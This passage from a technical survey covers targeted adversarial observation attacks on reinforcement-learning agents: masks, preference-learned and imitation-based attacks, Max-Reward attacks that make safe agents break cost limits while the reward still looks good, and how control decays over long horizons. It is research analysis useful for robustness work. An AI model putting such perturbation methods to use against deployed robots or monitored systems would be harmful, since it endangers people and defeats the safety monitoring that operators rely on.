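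In a revised version of this work, *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) trained masks on 10,000 frames from the victim's own games and added a cap on the change to any one pixel. With a cap of at least 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 10 grey levels, and a weak enough size penalty, the masks consistently made the DQN agent behave like Rainbow, with a match rate above 99 per cent. The masks still worked once the victim was playing like another agent, which is a little surprising because they were trained only on the victim's own games. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that a mask moves every screen, familiar or not, into a region where the victim always picks the same action.

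In one setting of the same experiments, masks induced the wanted action 85 per cent of the time, but the victim's score never reached Rainbow's. The one-step gradient method, limited to the newest frame, got to about 75 per cent in Space Invaders and also fell short. Hussenot and colleagues infer from results like these that the match rate has to pass a threshold before the overall behaviour matches. That threshold need not be the same everywhere. In Tretschk and colleagues' Pong experiments, match rates from 86 to 95 per cent were enough for the simpler attack to do as well as agents trained for the centre reward. Wrong actions may matter less in Pong because several of its joystick actions do the same thing, and because a paddle that makes one wrong move often has time to get back.

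The original version of the work found untrained victims harder to control than trained agents, because they needed larger perturbations. The later version, *CopyCAT*, concludes that they are easier to fool, because the one-step gradient method controlled them at least as well as the masks did. These conclusions could both be right if an untrained network needs a larger perturbation to change its choice but responds to it more predictably, so that a single gradient step is accurate enough.

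### Learning the target from preferences

For a robot arm, it can be hard to write down a reward for "close the drawer instead of opening it", and harder still to build a policy that does it. RAT, the attack by Bai and colleagues, asks only for comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot and says which is closer to the behaviour the attacker wants. From many such answers, the attacker learns a reward model $\hat r$ that predicts which clip the person will prefer:

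$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}$$

Here $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total predicted rewards for clips 1 and 2. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability 0.88. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these predictions agree with the person's answers.

The attacker uses the learned reward to train an "intention policy", which controls the robot without the victim. At the same time, it trains a perturbing network to bring the attacked victim's action probabilities close to those of the intention policy. This resembles Qiaoben and colleagues' attack, except that their deceptive policy is trained to minimize the victim's reward, while the intention policy is trained to do what the person preferred. Another network, the weighting function, determines how much each state counts when RAT trains the perturbing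 network.

RAT also collects training data in an unusual way. In each practice episode, the attacked victim acts for a random number of steps, and then the intention policy takes over and finishes the episode. This adds situations that the victim might not reach by itself. For example, the victim never closes a drawer early in training, so an attacker that watched only the victim might never see a closed one.

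Bai and colleagues tested RAT on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a collection of manipulation problems. The tasks were opening and closing a window, a drawer and a faucet, and locking and unlocking a door. In the "manipulation" scenario, the attacker wanted the arm to go to a place far from its proper target. In the "opposite" scenario, the attacker wanted a victim trained for one task to do the reverse. An attack succeeded if it brought the relevant object or arm within a few centimetres of the attacker's goal.

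RAT succeeded in 72.5 to 99 per cent of attempts in each of the sixteen settings. The table gives averages over the eight tasks in each scenario, calculated from Bai and colleagues' results.

| Attack | Manipulation, average success | Opposite, average success |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL, true target reward | 63% | 24% |
| SA-RL, learned target reward | 13% | 14% |
| PA-AD, true target reward | 1% | 23% |
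| PA-AD, learned target reward | 1% | 26% |
| Random noise | 0% | 1% |

SA-RL and PA-AD began as untargeted attacks, but Bai and colleagues trained both on a reward for the target behaviour, so both ran as targeted attacks. These figures therefore don't test whether untargeted attacks rarely produce a chosen behaviour, though that may well be true. With the true target reward, SA-RL beat RAT on two manipulation tasks, closing a window (99 per cent against 72.5) and opening a drawer (100 against 97.5).

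Tests with parts of RAT removed suggest that its advantage comes mostly from the intention policy, which can already do the target task. In the manipulation scenario's drawer-opening task, success fell from 99 per cent to 22 per cent without the intention policy, to 68 per cent without the mixed practice episodes, and to 91 per cent without the weighting function. In the opposite scenario's faucet-opening task, removing the weighting function raised success from 84 per cent to 90 per cent. The weighting function contributes little to the attack, although it takes up much of the paper's theory.

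The "human preferences" in these experiments came from a program that compared the true target reward of two clips and always chose the clip with the higher reward. This shortcut is common and reasonable for quick experiments, but a person would make mistakes and would have to supply up to 9,000 answers per task. RAT's success rate at opening a drawer in the manipulation scenario was 97 per cent with 9,000 answers and 66 per cent with 3,000.

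The attack budget was 0.1 in the $L_\infty$ norm, so RAT could change each number in the observation by up to 0.1. Bai and colleagues don't give a unit. Meta-World describes positions in metres, so if those values weren't rescaled, the attacker could misreport each coordinate by 10 centimetres. That would be twice the distance within which a manipulation attempt counted as successful, and too large to fit the paper's conclusion, which describes the change as "imperceptible". In separate tests with budgets from 0.02 to 0.15, every method did better as the budget grew.

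RAT also attacked two simulated walkers controlled by Decision Transformers, networks that learn from recorded behaviour to predict the next action in a sequence. Under attack, one walker trained to run forward ran backwards quickly or held a kind of push-up, and the other balanced on one foot. These examples show the range of behaviours an attacker can choose, but they are pictures without success rates, so they don't show how reliable the control was.

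### Learning the target from demonstrations

RAT, the action-copying attack and Tretschk and colleagues' perturbation network all need gradients from the victim. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) propose the Behavior Imitation Attack, which doesn't need them. The attacker performs and records the wanted behaviour a few times, then learns perturbations that make the victim imitate the recordings.

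The basic version borrows from a standard method of imitation learning. It trains two networks against each other:

1. The attacking network $\nu$ shows the victim false observations, within the budget, and the attacker records the true states and the victim's actions.
2. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell these state–action pairs from those in the demonstrations. $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the attacked victim.
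3. The attacking network receives the reward $-\ln D(s,a)$ for each pair and learns to collect more of it.
4. The attacker repeats these steps with the improved networks.

If the discriminator assigns a 90 per cent probability that a pair came from the victim, the reward is about 0.1. If it assigns only 10 per cent, the reward is about 2.3. The attacking network therefore receives the highest reward when the victim behaves so much like the demonstrator that the discriminator classifies the victim's pairs as the demonstrator's.

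Like SA-RL, the attack treats the fixed victim as part of the environment and learns by trial and error, so it needs no gradients from the victim. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of measures of the difference between the attacked victim's behaviour and the target, minimising the difference is the same as maximising a suitable reward in that environment. A second version doesn't need access to the victim's actions, because its discriminator uses only the change from one state to the next to classify whether the behaviour resembles a demonstration.

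Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on ten Meta-World tasks in five opposing pairs, with each victim trained on the opposite of the attacker's task. The demonstrations were 20 episodes from a policy trained on the attacker's task, although four episodes worked almost as well. They standardised the observations and set the perturbation budget to 0.3 in the $L_\infty$ norm, so the attacker could shift each value by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

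The table gives the average reward the victim earned in the attacker's task over 50 episodes. "Target policy" is an agent trained directly for that task. The "per-step gradient" attack has white-box access and a copy of the target policy, and tries to make the victim match that policy's action at each step separately.

| Attacker's task | Target policy | Per-step gradient | SA-RL, true target reward | Imitation, actions seen | Imitation, actions hidden | Random noise |
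|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4543 | 1666 | 4505 | 3962 | 4036 | 947 |
| Open window | 4508 | 515 | 506 | 566 | 557 | 322 |
| Close drawer | 4868 | 2891 | 4658 | 4760 | 4626 | 1069 |
| Open drawer | 4713 | 953 | 1499 | 1556 | 1445 | 841 |
| Close faucet | 4754 | 1092 | 3409 | 3316 | 3041 | 897 |
| Open faucet | 4544 | 2541 | 1448 | 3031 | 2718 | 1372 |
| Press handle | 4546 | 1994 | 4625 | 4631 | 4627 | 1865 |
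| Pull handle | 4442 | 2198 | 3617 | 4268 | 4193 | 1426 |
| Lock door | 3845 | 640 | 1937 | 2043 | 1906 | 589 |
| Unlock door | 4690 | 531 | 3421 | 3336 | 3123 | 391 |

The attacker's control depended heavily on the task. When the target was closing the drawer or pressing the handle, the victim scored about as well as an agent trained for that task. When the target was opening the window, it scored 566 out of a possible 4508, not far above what random noise achieved. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the weak results for opening windows, opening drawers and locking doors to the large difference between the victim's normal behaviour and the target behaviour. If the target requires states and movements that never normally occur, small changes to the position the victim observes may not be enough to produce them.

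These rewards also include credit for partial progress, since even random noise earned several hundred points, so an attack that earned half the target policy's reward didn't necessarily complete the task half the time. Yamabe and colleagues also measured success rates with Meta-World's own criterion and reported the same overall trend.

The per-step gradient attack did worse than imitation on every task, although it had the most information about the victim. Yamabe and colleagues found that in many states it couldn't get the victim's action close to the target policy's, even after optimisation. The attack budget was often too small to induce the wanted action. An attacker that learns from whole episodes can still make progress by choosing among the actions it can induce, as Tretschk and colleagues' network did against the OpenAI agents. This doesn't always help, though. In the faucet-opening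 task, SA-RL planned ahead using the true target reward but earned only 1448 points, compared with 2541 for the per-step attack.

Hiding the victim's actions from the attacker made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, so two successive states reveal roughly what the arm did. Hiding the actions would probably matter more in a game with randomly moving enemies. Yamabe and colleagues also acknowledge that such attacks are less effective on image observations, which are a difficulty for SA-RL too.

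SA-RL with the true target reward performed much better here than in Bai and colleagues' tests. On the two door tasks, it made the victim earn 50 and 73 per cent of the target policy's reward, whereas in Bai and colleagues' opposite scenario it succeeded in only 8 per cent of attempts at each. The victims, budgets and measures of success all differed, so the results could both be correct, but RAT's lead over SA-RL may depend on how Bai and colleagues set up their tests. Yamabe and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include RAT.

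### When any unsafe state will do

Some attackers want the victim to do something dangerous but don't care exactly what. Lowering the victim's return is a poor way to achieve this. Bai and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward by collecting coins. An untargeted attacker keeps the robot away from the coins, which may leave it wandering harmlessly around the room, whereas an attacker who wants damage would send it into a bomb.

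Safe reinforcement learning keeps the two things apart by giving the agent a cost as well as a reward. The reward measures how well it does its job, and the cost counts dangerous events such as collisions. The agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\ V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa,$$

where $V_r$ is the expected total reward, $V_c$ is the expected total cost and $\kappa$ is the cost that the designer will tolerate. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, proposed two attacks on agents of this kind. The Max-Cost attack chooses perturbations that make the total cost as high as possible. The Max-Reward attack makes the total reward as high as possible, which sounds like a favour.

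Raising the victim's reward can be dangerous because the agent gave up some reward to keep its cost within a limit. If the victim has learned the highest-reward policy that respects the limit, any policy with a higher reward must break it. An attacker who raises the victim's reward above its normal level therefore makes the agent unsafe, even without looking at the cost.

For example, suppose a car earns reward for the distance it covers, and its cost is the number of seconds it spends too close to another vehicle, with a limit of 10. Suppose also that an attacker can alter the speed the car reads from its sensors.

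| Attack | What the car does | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drives as fast as the limit allows | 80 | 10 |
| Lowest reward | Stops at the side of the road | 0 | 0 |
| Max-Cost | Follows other vehicles closely through slow traffic | 60 | 70 |
| Max-Reward | Drives too fast because its speed reading is too low | 100 | 40 |

The attack that reduces the reward most leaves the car completely safe. Max-Cost is the most dangerous attack, but it also cuts the reward by a quarter, which someone monitoring the reward would notice. Under Max-Reward, the cost is four times the limit, yet the car seems to perform better than before.

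In simulated robot tasks, Liu, Guo and colleagues found that attacks designed for ordinary agents didn't always make safe agents break their limits, but the Max-Reward attack was effective and kept the reward high.

The argument applies only if the victim sacrifices reward for safety and is close to the best policy within its safety limit. If the safest way to do a job also earns the most reward, unsafe behavior offers no extra reward. A mediocre victim may be able to earn much more reward while staying safe. Hussenot and colleagues' perturbations, for example, raised a DQN agent's score in Space Invaders by making it follow the policy of a Rainbow agent, which played the game better.

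## How control decays or persists over long horizons

Buddareddygari and colleagues' roadside pattern influenced a car for about 25 steps, while Tretschk and colleagues kept Pong agents pursuing a new goal for 40,000 frames at a time. If every step carried the same small risk of ending the attack for good, the Pong result would be practically impossible. Whether the attacker can recover from a failed perturbation matters at least as much as how often perturbations fail.

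### Plans that need every action

As in the five-cell corridor, a plan that needs all of its $H$ actions and allows no retries succeeds with probability $p^H$, where $p$ is the chance that each perturbation works:

| Success per step, $p$ | 20 steps | 40 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 96% | 89% |

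To succeed 70 per cent of the time without correcting its errors, an enchanting attack would need a per-step probability $p$ of producing the planned action of about 0.991 at 40 steps, or 0.982 at 20 steps, the longest horizon below 40 that Lin and colleagues tested. They don't report how often a perturbation produced the planned action. We can't tell from their results whether the perturbations were nearly perfect, replanning repaired the failures, or the test was easy to pass. Hussenot and colleagues later reached match rates above 95 per cent with a similar budget, so a very high $p$ is possible, but a $p$ of 0.95 would give only a 13 per cent success rate at 40 steps.

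The formula can overstate the required $p$ even for an attacker who never replans, because the victim would have taken some of the planned actions anyway. If this is true of 40 per cent of the steps, and the attack leaves those steps alone, only 24 of 40 actions need a perturbation, and the required $p$ falls from 0.991 to 0.985.

Failures may also cluster in certain episodes. Suppose every perturbation works from half of the starting states, while each works with probability 0.9 from the other half. The average is still 0.95, as in the first row of the table, but the attack succeeds at all 40 steps about 51 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. Yamabe and colleagues saw something like this with small budgets in the window-closing and drawer-closing tasks, where their attack worked perfectly in some episodes and failed completely in others. They suspect that some starting states require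 actions that the victim rarely takes. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how an attack will do over a whole episode.

### A bound from imitation learning

A victim that an attacker steers toward a target policy resembles a learner imitating an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a learner's errors can compound, and its bound on the lost reward grows with the square of the horizon. The same argument applies to the victim's deviations from the target policy.

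Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the target policy and $\pi_h$ the policy that the victim follows under attack. Suppose the attacked victim takes a wrong action with probability at most $q$ per step in the states that $\pi^\dagger$ visits, and the attacker's reward per step is between 0 and 1.

1. Start both policies in the same state and give them the same random events. Their paths are identical until the victim's first wrong action.
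2. The probability of at least one wrong action in $t$ steps is at most $tq$. The two distributions over states after $t$ steps therefore differ by at most $tq$ in total variation distance.
3. After a wrong action, the attacker can lose at most 1 per step. The expected loss at step $t$ is therefore at most $tq$.

Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi^\dagger)-J(\pi_h)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}tq\ =\ \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,q,$$

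where $J$ is the attacker's expected total reward. With $q=0.01$, the attacker can lose at most 8.2 of a possible 40 over 40 steps, and 72.6 of a possible 120 over 120 steps. If each wrong action cost reward only at the step where it happened, the limits would be 0.4 and 1.2.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to recover after a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound is tight even for decision processes with three states. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon, and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that a loss proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. With $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 10,000.

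Most environments are more forgiving than the worst case. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, which for an attack is

$$\mu=\max_{s,a}\Big[Q^\dagger\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big)-Q^\dagger(s,a)\Big].$$

$Q^\dagger(s,a)$ is the attacker's expected reward if the victim takes action $a$ and then follows the target policy. $\mu$ is therefore the most expected reward the attacker can lose from a single wrong action if the victim makes no further errors.

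Suppose the attacked victim plays for $t$ steps and the target policy then takes over. Delaying the takeover by one step adds no loss if the victim's action at that step is right, and at most $\mu$ if it is wrong. If $q'$ is the share of wrong actions along the victim's own path, the total expected loss is therefore at most $\mu q'H$. Since $q'$ is one minus the action match rate, this version of the bound uses a number that attack papers sometimes report.

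A match rate of 95 per cent over 100 steps means five wrong actions. If each reduces the attacker's return by at most $\mu = 1$, the attacker loses at most 5 of a possible 100. If one wrong action can lose the entire return, $\mu$ is 100 and the bound is useless. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) makes the same point about imitation, where replacing $H^2$ with $\mu H$ helps only when $\mu$ is small.

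The attacker's loss also depends on the type of reward. A state-targeted attacker who receives 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise can lose at most 1 in total, so the expected loss is at most $qH$. This agrees with the earlier calculation, because $1-(1-q)^H \le qH$.

Foster and colleagues also found that imitation learning often does much better than the quadratic bound. They trained imitators on a simulated walker and on the Atari game BeamRider, and normalised the total reward to compare different horizons. For a given number of demonstrations, the walker's loss didn't grow with the horizon, and BeamRider's shrank slightly. A longer demonstration contains more data, so the learner can make fewer mistakes per step. This may not help an attacker much, because an attacker's mistakes may come from the perturbation budget instead, and a longer game doesn't widen the set of actions the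 attacker can induce.

When actions are continuous, counting wrong actions is a poor measure, because the victim almost never matches a target force exactly. Small differences can grow through the dynamics. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitation learner's error can grow exponentially with the horizon in some problems, even with arbitrarily long demonstrations.

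### A victim that slips and comes back

A closed-loop attacker can try again after a failure. The following model illustrates how much difference this can make; its numbers don't come from an experiment.

At each step the victim is either on course, meaning where the attacker wants it, or off course. If it is on course, it slips off with probability 0.05. If it is off course, the attacker brings it back with probability 0.25. With $x_t$ for the probability of being on course after $t$ steps,

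$$x_{t+1}=0.95\,x_t+0.25\,(1-x_t),\qquad x_t=\tfrac56+\tfrac16\,(0.7)^t.$$

The probability falls from 1 to about 0.84 in ten steps, then settles at $0.25/(0.25+0.05) \approx 0.83$ for the rest of the attack.

Now suppose some failures are irreversible. At each step, an off-course victim still returns to course with probability 0.25, but it crashes with probability 0.02, and the attacker then loses it permanently. The table compares the probability of being on course in three versions of the model, each with a 5 per cent chance of slipping.

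| Steps | No recovery | Recovery | Recovery, with possible crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 84% | 83% |
| 40 | 13% | 83% | 75% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 83% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 83% | 4% |

The possibility of a crash barely matters over ten steps but determines the result over 1,000, so a short experiment could easily miss its effect.

This may explain why control could last for 40,000 frames in Pong. A paddle in the wrong place can usually move back, and a lost point brings a new ball. The attacker therefore gets repeated chances, and its goal of hitting the middle of the opponent's line doesn't depend on any one of them.

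The recovery probability depends on which actions the attacker can induce once the victim is off course. An attacker that plans ahead can also avoid states from which it couldn't recover. Yamabe and colleagues' task success rates are the clearest evidence that planning ahead matters. Their per-step gradient attack responds to each new state but chooses each perturbation separately. Averaged over the ten robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in 11 per cent of episodes, compared with 58 per cent for the version of their imitation attack that sees the victim's actions. The rates were 0 and 68 per cent for closing a faucet, and 6 and 100 per cent for pulling a handle.

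Partial control doesn't always lead to success, though. In the drawer-opening task, the victim under the imitation attack earned about a third of the target policy's reward but didn't open the drawer in any of the 50 episodes. None of the other attacks did better.

### Prediction errors and random events

An attacker that plans through a learned model adds errors of its own. Let $e$ be the model's error in predicting one step, and suppose that the environment multiplies any existing error by up to $L$ at each step. After $H$ predicted steps the error is at most

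$$e\,(1+L+L^2+\cdots+L^{H-1}).$$

With $L=0.9$, the error never exceeds $10e$. After 40 steps, it can reach $40e$ with $L=1$ and about $443e$ with $L=1.1$. $L$ also changes during a game. In Pong, a small error in the ball's predicted position hardly matters while the ball crosses the screen but matters a great deal when it reaches the edge of a paddle.

Replanning discards the accumulated error. With $L=1.1$, the attacker's prediction error is at most $57e$ with 20 steps left and at most $e$ with one step left. The attack is weakest at the start, because the attacker has to choose its first moves from its least accurate prediction. By the time the predictions are good, the victim may be too far from the target to reach it.

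There is little direct evidence for this source of decay. Lin and colleagues blamed poor predictions for the enchanting attack's weaker results in two games with many random enemies, but they didn't measure prediction error at different horizons. Attacks that learn from the victim's real behaviour, like the perturbation network in Pong, don't need a world model during the attack, so they avoid this problem.

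Random events limit every attacker, even one that knows the exact probabilities. If an enemy randomly blocks the only route to a target in one game out of five, and waiting would mean missing the deadline, no attack can succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. A closed-loop attacker can react to the enemy, but only with the time and actions available.

Yamabe and colleagues' attack, which learns from demonstrations, did worse when it had only one recorded episode. They attribute this to differences between starting states, which one recording can't cover, and expect attackers to need more recordings when events during the episode are also random.

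### Sensitive dynamics

Even without random events or prediction errors, two nearly identical states can lead to very different futures. The standard measure of this sensitivity is the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\ \frac1t\,\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}.$$

If two copies of a system start a tiny distance $d$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly $d\,e^{\lambda_1t}$, as long as that distance stays small. The copies converge if the exponent $\lambda_1$ is negative and separate if it is positive.

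Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for trained agents in seven simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained three agents each with SAC and TD3, which learn a policy without a world model, and three with Dreamer V3, which also learns a world model. They then introduced displacements of $10^{-4}$ at 20 starting states and followed the effects for 1,000 steps.

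SAC and TD3 had negative exponents in three simple tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging a pole upright), while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic in them. All three algorithms were chaotic when they controlled a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah". In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, and its movements clearly differed after 50 steps. When they replaced the agents with a controller that did nothing, the exponent was zero, so the sensitivity depended on the trained policy, not just the robot's body.

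These experiments changed the true state, which an observation attacker can't do directly. But if one false observation slightly changes the force on a joint, the next true state is slightly different, and that difference can grow in the same way. By contrast, a tiny change to the screen often doesn't change an Atari agent's chosen action.

Chaos makes it hard to plan far ahead. If $\lambda_1$ were 0.1 per step, an error of $10^{-4}$ would grow to 1 in about 92 steps. Making the model a thousand times more accurate would add only about 69 steps, since $\ln(1000)/0.1\approx69$. An open-loop attacker that tries to put a walker in an exact position at a distant step is therefore likely to fail. A closed-loop attacker has a better chance because it can correct errors while they are small. It might even benefit from this sensitivity to small changes, since a small push now can have a large effect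 later.

An agent's general behaviour can be predictable even when its dynamics are chaotic. In the systems that Young and Pugeault classify as chaotic, nearby paths separate but stay within a limited region of states. With Dreamer V3, the balanced pole kept circling through high-reward positions instead of settling in one. A walker's exact pose at step 500 may be impossible to predict even when the walker will almost certainly still be walking. Chaotic dynamics should therefore hinder an attacker more if it wants an exact state than if it wants a way of moving.

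Yamabe and colleagues' experiments with simulated running robots fit this. The researchers trained victim agents to run moderately well, then tried to make them run as well as a much better target policy. The table gives average reward per episode.

| Robot | No attack | Per-step gradient | SA-RL | Imitation attack | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3027 | 3975 | 4681 | 4423 | 4574 |
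| HalfCheetah | 2178 | 2823 | 4023 | 3602 | 3688 |
| Hopper | 1405 | 1673 | 3056 | 3198 | 3513 |

HalfCheetah is similar to the robot that was chaotic under all three algorithms in Young and Pugeault's tests, although nobody measured the Lyapunov exponents of these victims. Both learned attacks kept it running almost as well as the target policy or better. SA-RL, which maximised the running reward, did better than imitation on two of the three robots. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the imitation attack sometimes disturbed a victim that was already running well, because it tried to match the target policy's exact behaviour. Trying to control every action can make an attack less effective when the goal is to keep the victim running.

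Sensitivity can also make an attack harder to learn. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that the return can be a fractal function of a policy's parameters if $\lambda_1$ is larger than $-\ln\gamma$. The change in return is then only guaranteed to stay within a bound proportional to the size of the parameter change raised to the power $\alpha=-\ln\gamma/\lambda_1$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_1=0.1$, $\alpha$ is about 0.1, so halving the bound requires a parameter change about a thousand times smaller. An attacking network and its fixed victim together form one policy, so an attacker should face the same difficulty when training the network.

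### After the attack stops

An attacker can lose access to the victim's input by accident, as when the roadside pattern left the car's view, or can choose to stop. Either way, the victim goes back to its own policy. A DQN's frame stack holds the last altered frame for three more steps and then contains only true frames. The attack never changed the weights, so any effect that lasts longer must come from the state the attack put the victim in.

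In the five-cell corridor, if the attack stops when the victim is in cell 1, the victim turns around and collects its reward two steps late. It can't do this from cell 0, because the episode ends there. An attacker that wants a lasting effect has to keep attacking or bring the victim to a state from which the victim's policy can't recover.

Young and Pugeault in effect tested whether agents recover from a single small disturbance. In the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 agents returned to their original path, and their rewards converged too. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the paths remained different, and in one walker example the total reward varied greatly with the size of the initial disturbance. The disturbances weren't chosen to produce a particular outcome, so the results show that an effect can last but not that an attacker could choose it.

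Longer disturbances that end before the episode does have received less attention. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), which studies robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, notes that most tests keep the perturbation in place for the whole episode. It describes two earlier exceptions. One study introduced physical faults of varying duration in a robot's joints and found that recovery became less likely the longer they lasted. The other attacked world-model agents for half of a sequence and then stopped.

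Neither study compared the attack with a non-adversarial disturbance of the same length, so it isn't clear whether recovery failed because the disturbance was optimised or because it lasted so long. A robot that moves badly for 100 steps will often end up in an awkward position, whatever the cause.

An agent that is still learning can sometimes recover during an attack by adjusting its weights. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), the attacker perturbed DQN agents' observations while they were learning Pong and Breakout. When the attacker struck with probability 0.2 or 0.4 at each step, the agents' performance fell to a minimum and then improved while the attack continued. With probabilities of 0.8 and 1, they didn't recover during the experiment. An agent with fixed weights can't adapt this way, so repeating the same perturbation in the same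 state will work just as well each time.

### Why sensitivity early in an episode matters

An early change of action can affect everything that follows, while a late one has little time to do so. Yamabe and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the attacker's gain. Let $\bar G$ be the increase that the attack causes in the attacker's average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and let $\bar R$ be the largest possible reward in one step. Then

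$$\frac{\bar G^2}{2\bar R^2}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\Delta_0+\gamma\Delta_1+\gamma^2\Delta_2+\cdots\right).$$

$\Delta_t$ measures how much the attack changes the victim's action probabilities at step $t$. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unattacked and attacked probabilities, averaged over the states the victim would visit at that step without an attack.

The argument has three parts:

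1. The attacker gains only to the extent that the attack changes how often the victim visits each state and takes each action there.
2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the square of that change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. The divergence between the attacked and unattacked states at a given step is at most the sum of the action divergences at all earlier steps. A change of action at step $t$ can therefore contribute at every later step, and the steps from $t$ onwards have a combined discount weight of $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$.

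With $\gamma=0.99$, a change at step 100 has about 37 per cent of the weight of the same change at the first step, and a change at step 300 has about 5 per cent.

In the published version, Yamabe and colleagues mistakenly define the theorem's rewards as discounted totals, whereas their proof treats them as averages. With totals, the inequality can fail. Suppose a victim's first action leads with equal probability to a room where the attacker collects the maximum reward forever or to one where the attacker collects nothing, and an attack raises the probability of the first room to 0.6. If $\gamma=0.99$, the left side is about 50 with totals and the right side is about 2. With averages, the left side is 0.005 and the inequality holds. The factor $\gamma^t$ is the same in both cases.

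The theorem gives a loose upper limit on the attacker's gain. If the divergence is the same at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is informative only when the divergence is below 0.00005. The theorem also does not imply that late actions are harmless. In the slip-and-recovery model without crashes, the difference made by being off course shrinks by 30 per cent at each step, so being off course after the first step has almost no effect on where the victim is at step 40, while being off course at step 39 has a large effect. An attacker that cares only about the final state should then concentrate on the last few steps, but if an early mistake is irreversible, it has to get the early steps right as well.

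Yamabe and colleagues' attacks perturb the victim throughout the episode, so they don't directly test the claim about early steps. A direct test would attack only the first 50 steps in some episodes and only the last 50 in others, keeping the victim, budget and goal the same.

### Results at different horizons

All of the attackers in this table except Buddareddygari and colleagues' are closed-loop.

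| Study | Length of control | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | 25 steps | Fixed pattern, no correction | Car partly off the road on the straight section |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 to 120 steps | Plans through predicted frames | Over 70% success in three of five games for horizons below 40 |
| Yamabe and colleagues, per-step gradient | One episode | Chooses each perturbation separately | 11% average task success |
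| Yamabe and colleagues, imitation | One episode | Learns from demonstrations | 58% average task success, from 0 to 100% |
| Bai and colleagues | One episode | Learns from preferences | 72.5 to 99% success in each setting |
| Hussenot and colleagues | Whole games | Copies another agent's actions | Over 95% of actions matched in the best cases |
| Tretschk and colleagues | 40,000 frames from each start | Learns from a new reward | Centre hits comparable to agents trained for that goal |

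The table doesn't show that control improves with the horizon, because the studies measured success differently. Lin and colleagues required the victim to match one screen at one specific step. Tretschk and colleagues counted hits over a long run, so their attacker could miss many times and still do well. Hussenot and colleagues' 95 per cent is a share of actions, which isn't comparable to a success rate. If errors were independent, a plan that needed all of its 40 actions to go right would succeed only 13 per cent of the time at that rate.

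Bai and colleagues reported higher success rates than Yamabe and colleagues, but they tested under different conditions and their attacker had white-box access, so the rates don't establish that their attack is better. The roadside pattern's short reach may not be due to its being open-loop, because the pattern also left the victim's view.

The two rows from Yamabe and colleagues make the fairest comparison, since they share the same victims, tasks, budget and success criterion. The attackers still differ in more than planning. The per-step attacker has more information about the victim, and the imitation attacker trains for about six hours before attacking. Only Lin and colleagues varied the horizon over a wide range with the same method, but they had no baseline without an attack.

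## Attackers with less access, and attacks on robot policies in current use

Most of the attackers described so far knew the victim's weights or could run the victim as often as they liked, but someone attacking a working robot may be able to do neither. Most of the victims were small networks that played games or moved simulated robots, while a working robot's policy may be a much larger network that learned from recordings instead of rewards.

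### What the attacker can get from the victim

White-box access gives the attacker the victim's gradients. An attacker without them may still be able to query the victim by feeding it observations and recording its actions. With enough queries, it can learn an attack by trial and error, as in SA-RL and the imitation attack by Yamabe and colleagues. It can also train a substitute network to copy the victim's actions and compute perturbations on the substitute, which may transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim. An attacker that can't query the victim has to build its substitute from something else, such as recordings of the task.

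Transfer usually costs the attacker something, as it did when He and colleagues used the one-step gradient method in Breakout.

"Black-box" can describe any attacker without access to the victim's gradients, so the label alone isn't very informative. It also matters when the attacker has to make its queries. SimBA, a black-box attack designed for images, used 400 queries at every step in one set of experiments, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a moving robot. An attacker that makes all its queries beforehand, perhaps on its own copy of the robot, avoids this problem.

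### A black-box attack on agents that see pixels

The SimBA figure comes from *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on agents that control simulated robots from 84 × 84 colour images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

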